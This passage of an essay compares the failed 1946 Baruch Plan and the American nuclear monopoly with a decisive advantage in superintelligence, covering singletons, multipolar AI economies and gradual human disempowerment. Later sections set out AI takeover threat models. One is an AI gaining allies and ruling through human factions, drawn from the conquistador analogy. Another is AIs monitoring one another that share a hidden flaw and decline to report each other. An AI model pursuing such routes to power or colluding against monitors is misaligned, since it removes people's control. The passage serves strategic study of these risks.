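Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey uranium | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up once control works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | Run by the Authority | Left to each country |
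| Violators | Punished internationally, with no veto | Punished under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Removed for atomic violations | Kept |

Gromyko later told the commission's control committee that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

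Neither government seems to have expected much from the talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and continued the talks for propaganda. They cite the historians Craig and Radchenko for the view that the Soviet proposal was also propaganda, and perhaps a way to learn more about the American programme.

The Soviet position shifted that autumn, as cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, show. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of 12 October in which the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet case looked weak because Moscow seemed to oppose any verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection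 bodies.

The Department of Energy slightly overstates the deadlock when it writes that neither side showed the least inclination to change its stated position, since Molotov did offer inspectors. But they would have been under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and he did not offer international ownership of mines and plants. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control.

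The commission voted on 30 December 1946. The cable *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* reports that Poland tried to delay the vote. Australia suggested that the two objectors, the Soviet Union and Poland, could abstain and list the passages they disliked, and after lunch the United States pressed for a decision. A newspaper dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* says the commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with both objectors abstaining. The vote meant little because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Talks continued into 1948 without result.

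### Was there any deal to be had?

Stalin's determination to have his own bomb is the simplest explanation for the failure. He started his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke and continued it during the negotiations. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. This is a late recollection, though, and Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would keep American bombs, so Stalin's refusal may have been partly a response to what he expected of the Americans. But Zaidi and Dafoe give other reasons to think Stalin would have refused anyway. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, he does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he thought he could catch up.

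The Soviet fear of being outvoted was reasonable, as the vote of ten to none showed. Skobel'tsyn thought any international body controlling atomic energy would probably be American in practice. According to a parliamentary paper from the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegates later called the proposed agency an international trust that the United States would dominate through its majority. Yet Baruch could not have won Soviet agreement just by giving way on the veto, because Gromyko rejected the American proposals both as a whole and in their separate parts, and the Authority would still have owned Soviet mines and plants.

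The American terms also made agreement less likely. Under them, the United States would keep its monopoly throughout the transition, and the Soviet Union would have to reveal its secrets early. Many American officials saw no hurry to offer better terms, because they thought the Soviet Union was too backward to build a bomb soon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that comparing the two countries' industries was an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Other officials wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army. This was a more serious reason not to compromise, and any American negotiator would have faced it.

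The role of espionage is harder to judge. In early 1946, while Acheson's committee was at work, Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians disagree about whether the spying undermined American trust. Katherine Sibley argues that it did, and Gregg Herken takes the opposite view. Spying also made the American offer less valuable to the Soviets, because the United States was promising to release its knowledge by stages and Klaus Fuchs had already given them some of it.

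Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer thinking or better negotiators would have saved the plan. Success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two sides that were equal in both atomic and conventional forces. They concede that historians know far less about the Soviet side than the American. The United States also never tested Stalin by offering to destroy its bombs early. It is therefore fairly certain that no terms would have satisfied both governments, but less certain that Stalin would have refused every offer.

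### Would the Authority have been a singleton?

The Authority would not have been a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which requires both supremacy and control over much more than one technology. It would have governed uranium and the plants that used it, and left countries free to keep their armies, borders and taxes. It would have had no army, so the other members would have had to fight a great power to punish it, and in 1946 they could not easily have defeated the Soviet Union.

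Baruch's plan went further than the UN Charter, under which any of the five great powers can veto its own punishment. The plan removed that veto, so the other countries could have lawfully ordered action against any state, including the United States. But this legal right would not by itself have given them the power to carry it out.

The Authority's plants would also have been a weakness, because they were to be scattered around the world and a country could have seized the ones on its territory and started making bombs. The framers accepted this because they wanted the great powers to be roughly balanced if the Authority broke down, and this provision for its collapse made the Authority almost the opposite of a singleton.

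If the Authority had taken over the existing bombs and kept them, it would have had a nuclear monopoly and been closer to a singleton, though the same monopoly had not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. The Soviets worried less about the Authority's own power than about the countries that would control it. If the treaty had been enforceable, it would have given those countries a decisive strategic advantage in Pimpale's sense.

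### Who gives way first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but each wanted the other to take the first serious risk. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States wanted international agreement before it reduced its arsenal, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban before meaningful negotiations.

Neither order of inspection and disarmament was safe for both sides. If the Soviet Union had opened its mines and laboratories first, American war planners would have gained a list of bombing targets, which they badly lacked. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, Western Europe would have faced the Soviet army without them, and a hidden Soviet project might then have produced the world's only atomic bomb.

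Simple arithmetic shows how much trust the first move requires. Suppose a country gains G if both sides carry out the deal, and loses L if it moves first and the other side cheats. If p is the chance that the other side is sincere, moving first is worth the risk only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means p must be above L/(G + L). If the loss would be three times the gain, the country needs to be more than 75 per cent confident that the other side is sincere. In 1946, few people in either government had that much confidence in the other.

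Stages are meant to solve this problem. If the two sides could split the exchange into ten equal steps, and the victim of cheating at any step lost only a tenth of L, the required confidence would fall to about 23 per cent. Each completed step would also give them some reason to trust each other more. The UN resolution that set up the commission called for separate stages, each of which should build confidence for the next.

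But the concessions of 1946 could not be divided into equal steps. A survey of Soviet uranium would have revealed a great deal at once, and the Americans could not have unlearned it if the talks failed. The United States could have given up its bombs one at a time, but it would have kept nearly all of its advantage until it gave up the last few. Even after it destroyed them all, its scientists would still have known how to build more, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust that they would not.

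Inspection was another problem, and changing the timetable could not have solved it. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection thorough enough to assure the United States that the Soviets had no secret bomb would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. Inspectors could have guided an attack, and their presence might have weakened his hold on a closed society. Lighter inspection would have been easier for him to accept, but it would not have assured the Americans enough for them to give up their bombs.

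## What does the nuclear monopoly tell us about superintelligence?

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the American nuclear monopoly, which he calls only "vaguely analogous", to ask whether a power with a decisive strategic advantage would choose to form a singleton. He writes that between 1945 and 1949, and for some time afterwards, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to achieve one. In theory, it could have formed a singleton by force, building as many bombs as possible and threatening to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme. It could also have used its bombs as leverage to negotiate a strong world government, a United Nations without vetoes that had a nuclear monopoly and the authority to stop anyone else from building the bomb.

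Russell wanted the threat and Baruch offered a version of the bargain, but neither led to a singleton. Bostrom lists five things that can stop a human organisation from using such an advantage:

- preferences that extra resources do little to satisfy
- decision rules that do not aim for the best possible result
- confusion and uncertainty
- difficulty in coordinating its own members
- the costs of a takeover

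He thinks all five might restrain a superintelligent AI less than they restrain people. He concludes that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than the American example suggests. He gives no probability, and the American record supports some of the five much better than others.

### Preferences and risk

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. Bostrom first argues that few people have an "unbounded aggregative" utility function, in which every additional unit of a resource adds as much value as the last, without limit. He notes that a person will not usually stake all her money on a 50 per cent chance of doubling it, and that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. These bets break even on average, so an agent that valued every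 dollar or acre equally would be indifferent to them. If the odds were better, that agent would take the bets, while a person or state might still refuse.

Suppose a power holds 40 per cent of the world and can try to take the rest, with an even chance of ending up with everything or nothing. If its utility equals its share, the attempt is worth 0.50 and keeping its share is worth 0.40, so it tries. If its utility is the square root of its share, the attempt is still worth 0.50, but keeping its share is worth √0.4, or about 0.63, so it refuses. The table gives the chance of success each kind of agent would need before trying.

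| Share already held | Utility equals share | Utility is square root of share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 10% | Over 32% |
| 40% | Over 40% | Over 63% |
| 70% | Over 70% | Over 84% |

Both kinds of agent become more careful as they have more to lose. In Grace's reading group, Larks applied this reasoning to the nuclear monopoly, arguing that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of global hegemony and destruction. An AI with no aversion to risk, Larks wrote, might accept the same gamble to gain everything it could eventually reach in space.

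The example assumes that a power that refuses the gamble will keep its 40 per cent. If the cautious power thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival will later destroy it, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 0.63, or 0.44, so it takes the gamble. It would do so at any chance above about 21 per cent. Russell's argument for an ultimatum was similar, since he thought a later war would be far worse. Truman's government was less pessimistic because it expected containment to work. American restraint may therefore have depended as much on a forecast as on an attitude to risk, and a government or an AI with a gloomier forecast could attack without being any more ambitious.

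### Rules, uncertainty and coordination

People also follow rules that do not maximise anything. Some settle for an outcome that is good enough, which economists call satisficing, and some refuse to do certain things whatever the result. Bostrom adds that decision-makers often seem to be acting out an identity or a social role. Truman seemed to do this when he publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators. Bostrom is right that an AI need not be like this, but its designers might succeed in giving it such rules, so his argument does not show that an AI would probably lack these restraints.

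Uncertainty restrains people most when an action is irreversible and has no precedent. Revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, even when they overthrow the old order. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might see its situation more clearly and hesitate less.

In the American case, though, better knowledge could have made an attack either more or less likely. If the government had known when the Soviet bomb would arrive, it might have hurried to attack. But it would have had a better reason to wait if it had trusted the Harmon committee's forecast that the Soviet army would keep advancing after 70 cities had been bombed. Better knowledge makes an attack more likely only if the attack would work.

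Some uncertainty would also remain because, as Fearon argued, nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made the same point in an interview with Rodriguez, calling even a strike that was 95 per cent effective an enormous gamble.

The coordination problem resembles the one Davidson saw in a bloc of countries, because people who seize power together have reason to fear one another. In Bostrom's example, 60 people out of 100 disenfranchise the other 40, and 35 of the 60 can then turn on the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer to keep the existing rules. There is little sign that American leaders held back for this reason, although they had to consider Congress, the public and their allies.

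A single unified AI would not have this problem. But a project might run thousands of copies of its AI, and whether they would act as one agent depends on how alike their goals are.

### The cost of a takeover

Bostrom thinks a negotiated world government might have required fairly little sacrifice from the United States, but that the losses from conquest by nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably large", even during the monopoly. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale quotes a remark about such a war attributed to President Eisenhower, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

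Better technology could greatly reduce these harms. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and hardly anything damaged. With a still larger lead, it might persuade most people everywhere to lay down their arms. If it then set up a fair and representative world government, he isn't sure there would be any convincing moral objection.

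Many people would object that nobody asked them and that persuasion designed by a superintelligence may leave them no real choice. But Bostrom is right that the temptation would be much stronger, and no American president ever faced it.

### If people still give the orders

Bostrom contrasts human organisations with an AI that acts for itself. If people keep control of the AI, its owner will be a government or company, and human restraint may still matter. Bostrom accepts this for coordination. He notes that a group controlling an AI might also fear being overthrown from within, unless its members had found new ways to make binding promises.

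Even an obedient AI could weaken its owner's restraint. It could let its owner win with fewer losses, confidently predict success, and do the work of people who might refuse. An atomic attack in 1948 would have needed assembly crews, airmen and allies willing to lend their runways, whereas a ruler with obedient machines would have far fewer people to persuade.

An owner might also attack for what it considers good reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for halting every competing and possibly unsafe AI project by using an AI that does what its makers intend. The motive is to prevent a catastrophe, as it was for Russell. Pimpale thinks anyone willing to use a decisive advantage should take the first workable one, because waiting for a better one may let rivals catch up. The United States did not face quite this pressure, since its nuclear superiority kept growing for several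 years after its monopoly ended.

### How an AI lead would differ from the bomb

A bomb can only destroy things or threaten to. AI can help plan a war, run weapons factories and design its own successor, so a lead in AI may compound in a way that a lead in bombs could not. As Delaney points out, the leader could also use its AI to interfere with a rival's AI development. By contrast, in 1946 the United States didn't even know where the important Soviet plants were.

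Bombs also took years to produce. In the discussion under Paul Christiano's post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one reader rejected the comparison with AI because the United States invented the bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until after 1950, whereas anyone can copy software as soon as it exists. Another answered that an AI still has to "make atoms move" before anything really bad can happen. A third replied that an AI could do plenty of harm just by moving electrons.

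Both sides have a point. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 suggest that an AI leader might gain an advantage in intelligence and cyberattack almost at once. Its advantage in weapons might come only some years later, as it did for the United States.

Because AI is easy to copy, a leader could deploy it quickly, but a rival could also steal it and quickly end the leader's monopoly. Even with Fuchs's help, the Soviet Union took four years to build its bomb, whereas a rival could run a stolen AI system as soon as it had enough suitable computers.

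Military writers have recently examined the comparison more closely. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, finds the analogy imperfect but partly useful. Some inventors of each technology have warned of catastrophe, and nuclear deterrence theory is still the richest body of thought about rivals who can destroy each other.

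Rehman stresses that the arrival of a superintelligence may be harder to detect than a nuclear test. In 1949 British and American weather aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. Nobody has an equivalent way to detect a superintelligence, and people may take a long time to agree that a system is one. A rival might then miss its chance to respond, or panic over a system that was no great threat. The leader might also not recognize its advantage until it had lost it.

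Hiroshima also changed world politics immediately, but AI may take longer to have its effect. Rehman cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who has found that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through a country, and that a state's ability to adopt them often matters more than its ability to invent them. If AI follows this pattern, its first owner may gain little from being first. But people had to learn to use those earlier technologies, and a superintelligence might do much of the work of adoption itself.

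Rehman also notes that states built the first atomic bombs in isolation, while private companies lead in AI and much of the recent progress has come from openly published models. Nuclear weapons also had no aims of their own, so governments could control them by controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command. The owner of a superintelligence would have to control the machine as well, and if that failed, the owner's restraint would no longer matter.

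*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, goes further and describes AGI as an asymmetric weapon that exceeds nuclear precedents. It imagines a "phantasmal war", in which breaking down a society's cohesion and shared sense of reality does far more damage than bombs. Nuclear threats would be a poor defence against such an attack, since the victim might not know who was responsible, or even that it was under attack. This is only a scenario, and the article does not show that an AI could do this.

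### Rivals who already have the bomb

In one respect, an AI leader would begin in a worse position than the United States did in 1945, when no other country could destroy an American city. The research institute LawAI notes that a country with AGI might be tempted to attack before its rivals built their own, but that the United States and Russia already have enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against even an overwhelming conventional attack.

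Those weapons deter only if they can survive a first strike. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had fully working intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more varied, and the Soviet Union would have been strongly tempted to attack before it lost the chance. The essay argues that this didn't happen because progress was slow enough for each side to protect its ability to retaliate. With AI doing the research, progress might be too fast for a rival to do so.

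Rehman expects the contest between hiding and finding nuclear forces to speed up but not end, because AI could also help the side that hides. It could run groups of underwater drones that imitate a submarine, or insert false images into a rival's satellite pictures. Any decisive lead in finding these forces might therefore be brief and hard to recognise at the time. A leading state that doubted its own information would have reason not to strike, although the same doubt might frighten its rivals into building more weapons.

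### Domination unavailable, or declined?

People draw opposite lessons from the monopoly. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one reader argues that the United States "did not and could not" use its bombs to assert superiority over the Soviet Union. If so, being the only country with a revolutionary weapon is not enough to control the world. Christiano thinks the United States probably did have a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet bomb, but chose not to press it. If he is right, the monopoly is weak evidence about how hard it is to take over the world, and better evidence about the choices of the leaders who could have tried.

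Christiano guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was enough for a decisive advantage and that a two-year lead would not have been, though he asked readers who knew the history better to correct him. He roughly estimates that, including the cost of the Manhattan Project, the bombs made during the war cost about as much as firebombing per person they could kill. By 1950 they were about ten times cheaper. The bomb's large cost advantage over older weapons therefore appeared just as the monopoly was ending, which supports the view that domination was not yet possible. One reader thought a decisive advantage would have taken a lead of about ten years.

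Another objection is that other technologies, as well as the bomb, might have decided the Second World War if one side had simply been given four years of progress in them. Examples include tanks, fighter aircraft and codebreaking. On this view, the length of the lead matters more than the type of weapon, and an AI that compressed decades of research into a year could give its owner a much longer lead than the United States ever had.

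A decisive advantage is better described as "unavailable" to the United States in 1946. Bostrom's wording, that the country may have been in a position to *achieve* one, fits the later years better. In that sense the United States did decline to prepare for conquest, but that is easier than declining a conquest that is ready to carry out.

### How much can one case show?

One ambiguous case should change anyone's mind very little. Suppose you have no idea how often powers with a decisive advantage refrain from using it, and consider every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Your best estimate is then 50 per cent, and one clear case of restraint should raise it to 67 per cent. If q is the probability that the United States had the advantage, the new estimate is (3 − q)/(6 − 3q). With q at 30 per cent, the estimate rises only to 53 per cent, because a power without the advantage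 would not have taken over the world anyway.

The outcome also doesn't show whether restraint was wise. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but that the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A reader of Christiano's post concluded that if the Cold War really had a 90 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, von Neumann was right to want an attack. If deterrence made peace likely, he was badly wrong. The absence of war is consistent with either good luck or a stable peace. A future leader who believes the world was lucky may decide not to rely on luck again.

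### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru seem to support the opposite conclusion. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred men and brought down the Aztec empire, and in the 1530s Francisco Pizarro did much the same to the Incas. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He also cites the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean in about six years.

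Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary for these conquests but far from overwhelming. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and the Aztecs nearly wiped them out several times. He describes conquest as largely diplomatic. The conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them to win the next one, so it never has to defeat everybody at once.

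A common objection is that the conquests were mostly due to disease. Smallpox and other European illnesses killed enormous numbers of people who had no immunity. Before reading further into the history, Kokotajlo predicted in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that disease had mattered in Peru mainly by reducing the Inca forces and setting off a civil war. Even if disease had cut the Aztecs' strength by nine-tenths, they would still have greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its leaders and chain of command, so its power may fall by much more than nine-tenths. Disease does not explain the Portuguese victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had already been exposed to European illnesses.

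Another objection is that a few hundred Spaniards did not conquer Mexico by themselves. According to Kokotajlo, local allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Many of them hated Aztec rule and, as a member of Grace's reading group pointed out, wrongly expected to keep their privileges afterwards. The Spaniards then governed largely through existing local elites and took a very long time to gain direct control. The last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933.

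The Spaniards' need for allies weakens the claim that superior technology alone gave them a decisive advantage, but it strengthens Kokotajlo's point about AI, because an AI could find allies too. In Grace's group he suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy and somehow in charge when the fighting ended. An AI that won this way would not have to destroy every nuclear arsenal, because it could rule through governments that had nuclear weapons.

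The conquests are an imperfect guide. The Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans and misjudged what they would do, while governments today have had years of warning about AI. The conquistadors who succeeded are also much better known than the expeditions that found little and starved. And Cortés and Pizarro set out to conquer, whereas Truman's government never did. They took two empires despite having a much smaller material advantage than the United States had in 1945, so what the holder of an advantage wants and whom it can recruit may matter as much as how far ahead it is.

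## Would a world of many superintelligences stay that way?

If no project gets far enough ahead to rule the others, or if the leader chooses not to, the world after superintelligence will start out divided. The United States, China, a few companies and a group of smaller countries might all have systems of similar ability. Each power would run millions of copies of its AI, which would write software, manage factories, advise ministers and watch the other powers' copies. People might do very little of the work.

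### Cheap workers

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about the economics of a world with many superintelligences. According to *Superintelligence 17*, notes from Grace's reading group, he assumes that cheap machines that can replace people arrive quickly, that there is little regulation, and that property rights hold. Human wages then fall to roughly the price of the machines that can do the same work, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Total income is very large, and owners of capital receive practically all of it.

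Robin Hanson worked out one version in detail in *The Age of Em*. An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, which thinks and works as that person would. Hanson expected ems to arrive before other kinds of AI were halfway to human ability. That now looks wrong, since other AI is far advanced and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his economic analysis depends on workers being cheap to copy, whether or not they are brain emulations.

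Suppose the computer for one artificial worker costs $20,000 and lasts four years, and electricity and upkeep add $3,760 a year. The worker then costs $8,760 a year, or $1 an hour if it never stops. If it earns $50 an hour, it brings in $438,000 a year, enough to buy computers for about twenty more. Owners will keep adding copies until competition pushes the wage down close to $1. A person who does the same job for 2,000 hours a year will then earn about $2,000.

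Savings could make up for this. If the boom raised the return on capital to 30 per cent, someone with $200,000 would receive $60,000 a year without working, while someone with $1,000 would receive $300.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects machines to go on complementing people. Those who work well with machines would become very rich and pay others to be their coaches, companions and servants. *Superintelligence 17* argues in reply that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see why anyone would pay the person more than the machine costs to run. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, allow one exception, for work that customers want a human to do, such as making goods by hand.

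Artificial workers could become poor too. If new minds receive a share of a common pool, the lineages that copy themselves most will multiply until resources run short. If output doubled every year and the number of minds doubled every month, output per mind would fall by a factor of 2,048 within a year. Bostrom notes that parents could prevent this by paying for their own offspring. Moving into space would not solve the problem because, as one reader pointed out, the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the hundredth and two-hundredth years, that volume would grow at most eightfold, while a population that doubled every decade would grow about a thousandfold.

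Hanson thinks a poor em's life could still be pleasant. He writes that poor ems would spend much of their time working but need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness (quoted by Bryan Caplan on Econlib, 2016). Caplan thinks Hanson greatly overstates how good such a life would be.

Bostrom also imagines most humans as idle and very poor, living on small savings or state support and unable to afford the medicines and other technologies around them. *Superintelligence 18*, the notes for the following week, considers this unlikely, since humans with some capital would do well unless others stole it or cheated them out of it, or the human population grew too much.

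*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) is less confident. Early industrialists had much less capital than landowners but overtook them because factories earned higher returns and were easier to expand. Similarly, people who own today's land and shares may not own the AI systems and computing power that matter later. Being overtaken did not in itself make the landowners poor, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose power than that they would go hungry.

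### What competition selects for

Competition could also change what kinds of minds exist. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that evolution produced play, music and friendship because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and would not preserve them if they stopped being useful. In one of his scenarios, minds that only work displace minds that take time to enjoy themselves. In another, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until no conscious individual is left to benefit from what might still be an advanced civilisation.

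The process can be slow and still eliminate nearly all of a group's share. Suppose a group with 99 per cent of all resources spends a little on enjoyment and grows by 90 per cent a year, while a group with the other 1 per cent reinvests everything and doubles yearly. The second group will have half of all resources after about 90 years, and 99 per cent after about 180. The first group can't prevent this by persuading most others to spend on enjoyment too, because one lineage that refuses can outgrow them all. Bostrom therefore thinks only a singleton could reliably control where evolution leads.

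Paul Christiano disagrees. In *Why might the future be good?*, he argues that natural selection among agents who plan ahead favors patience over selfishness. Someone who wants the universe to be full of happy people has as much reason to save, expand and resist attack as someone who wants it full of copies of himself. In the example above, the first group could postpone its enjoyments and keep its share.

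Christiano thinks evolution favored narrower drives in the past because animals do not plan far ahead and human parents cannot pass on their values exactly. Machines might be able to do both. The most influential agents in a thousand years would then be the ones that cared about that time from the beginning, just as patient investors end up with most of the money.

A reader objected that someone would have to build such far-sighted machines before much selection happened, give them altruistic values, and make them efficient enough to compete with cruder designs. Christiano accepted that values could change during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this well at over 50 per cent, but lower than 90.

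His argument shows that good values could survive competition, but not that anyone would get to act on them. The patient group has to postpone its enjoyment as long as a rival reinvests everything. It can spend only when its share is safe, for example because the powers have agreed on borders they can all defend.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of a divided world even if no AI or government took it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, which has limited the damage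 they could do.

AI could remove this dependence. Governments that live on oil money already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and governments that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. Automated police and soldiers would not disobey an unpopular order. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes an extreme economic case, in which banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, which produce goods only for one another.

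Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In the absolute case, they cannot meet their basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

The usual remedies could make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people keep their purchasing power but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Competition adds pressure to hand decisions to AI, since a company or country that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. This is especially dangerous in a multipolar world, because no authority can make all the competitors slow down.

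Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such accounts leave out politics. In them, feedback only ever strengthens the trend, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people form movements, fight over new technologies and sometimes reverse course. They also act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank, so fear of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists.

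The possibility of popular resistance is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their wealth to shape laws and opinion, and governments to use AI to stop protests before they grow. Timing probably matters most, because a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers. Even if a movement succeeded in one country, rival countries would be free to continue unless they had similar movements or an agreement.

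Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output and of major business decisions, and strengthening human control before that share gets too large. But they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends giving ordinary people AI that answers to them individually, and making institutions more democratic. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them in advance.

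### How a divided world could unite

A divided world could become a singleton in any year, and Bostrom thinks a singleton might then last for ever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every challenge from within. If the chance of a singleton forming were 1 per cent each year, a divided world would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

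A second technological jump is one way a multipolar world could become a singleton. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* suggested that a world of ems might have many powers only until somebody built a much better AI from scratch. Rival superintelligences could likewise be evenly matched until one of them made a discovery in weapons or AI design. Another reader thought that runaway population growth might prevent this by leaving nobody with money to spare for research. That seems doubtful, since a state could still tax its poor inhabitants to fund the research.

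Powers could also merge. Two might combine to dominate a third, or a bloc might expand until it produced most of the world's output and could outgrow everyone else. Human alliances and companies become harder to manage as they get bigger, but an organisation staffed by copies of one loyal mind might have much less trouble with this, so it could keep absorbing others.

A treaty could create a singleton without conquest. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls an outcome unipolar if one nation uses a decisive strategic advantage to control the future, and multipolar if no nation has such an advantage before the end of this century. Yet some of its multipolar stories end in something close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

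| Story | Label in the essay | Would independent powers remain? |
|---|---|---|
| A secret project wins and can demand anything | Unipolar | No |
| Rivals discover the project but accept token concessions, and it wins | Unipolar | No |
| Nuclear states jointly build one superintelligence to serve all their governments | Multipolar | Probably not |
| Rivals catch a secret project and force it to join a shared one | Multipolar | Probably not |
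| The winner gives up its power and gives everyone a roughly equal say | Multipolar | Depends on what replaces it |
| Threats of sabotage keep rivals level until AIs enforce a treaty between them | Multipolar | Depends on who controls the enforcers |

The essay gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project aims for a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it aims for a multipolar one. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at a quarter for a unipolar attempt and three-quarters for a multipolar one. That implies about a 58 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 17 per cent chance of a unipolar world that avoids it and a 25 per cent chance of a multipolar world that does. These are one person's guesses, and they don't give the probability of a singleton, because the catastrophes include takeovers by AI, and a single AI that took over would also be a singleton.

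The powers could agree to such a treaty out of fear. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn consider a cheap "doomsday device" that almost anyone could build once somebody had invented it. Stopping everyone from building one could take extreme global surveillance and cooperation, and the powers might accept a common authority rather than risk the device being built. They might also gradually unite without a treaty if their AIs came to hold the same values.

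### What could keep it divided

Strong defenses would let unequal powers coexist, as nuclear weapons do today. The spread of technology also helps by keeping the gaps between powers small. But it helps less if the technology is a weapon that favors whoever strikes first, because every power then has a reason to strike before the others do.

The powers might also police one another. In a talk at Stanford in October 2007, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a large community of people and AIs living under a constitution. He thought people would be too slow to supervise the machines, "but AIs could monitor AIs". Each member would want to follow the law and have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. Omohundro said that thinking about the idea was only beginning, according to a transcript by a member of Grace's reading group.

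If ten equally strong AIs agreed to enforce laws among themselves, a lone lawbreaker would face nine opponents. But a coalition of six could rob the other four, who would be too weak to enforce the law. The AIs monitoring one another might also be copies of one system with the same hidden flaw, in which case none would report the others. And a pact to protect the AIs from one another would not need to include people.

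If the law were strong enough to restrain any coalition, the world might no longer be multipolar. Readers of *Superintelligence 18* discussed a society in which each family of copied minds supported its own members and a central power stopped families from attacking one another. One reader objected that anybody who assumes a monopoly on power has gone "back to a singleton scenario". Mutual policing preserves a multipolar world only if its members keep enough strength to resist the enforcers.

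Distance could keep powers independent where law cannot. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a ruler on Earth would hear of a rebellion there over four years late, and any force it sent would take even longer to arrive. But distance also makes monitoring harder, and settlers would have to leave before anyone could stop them or claim their destination first.

### When division could last

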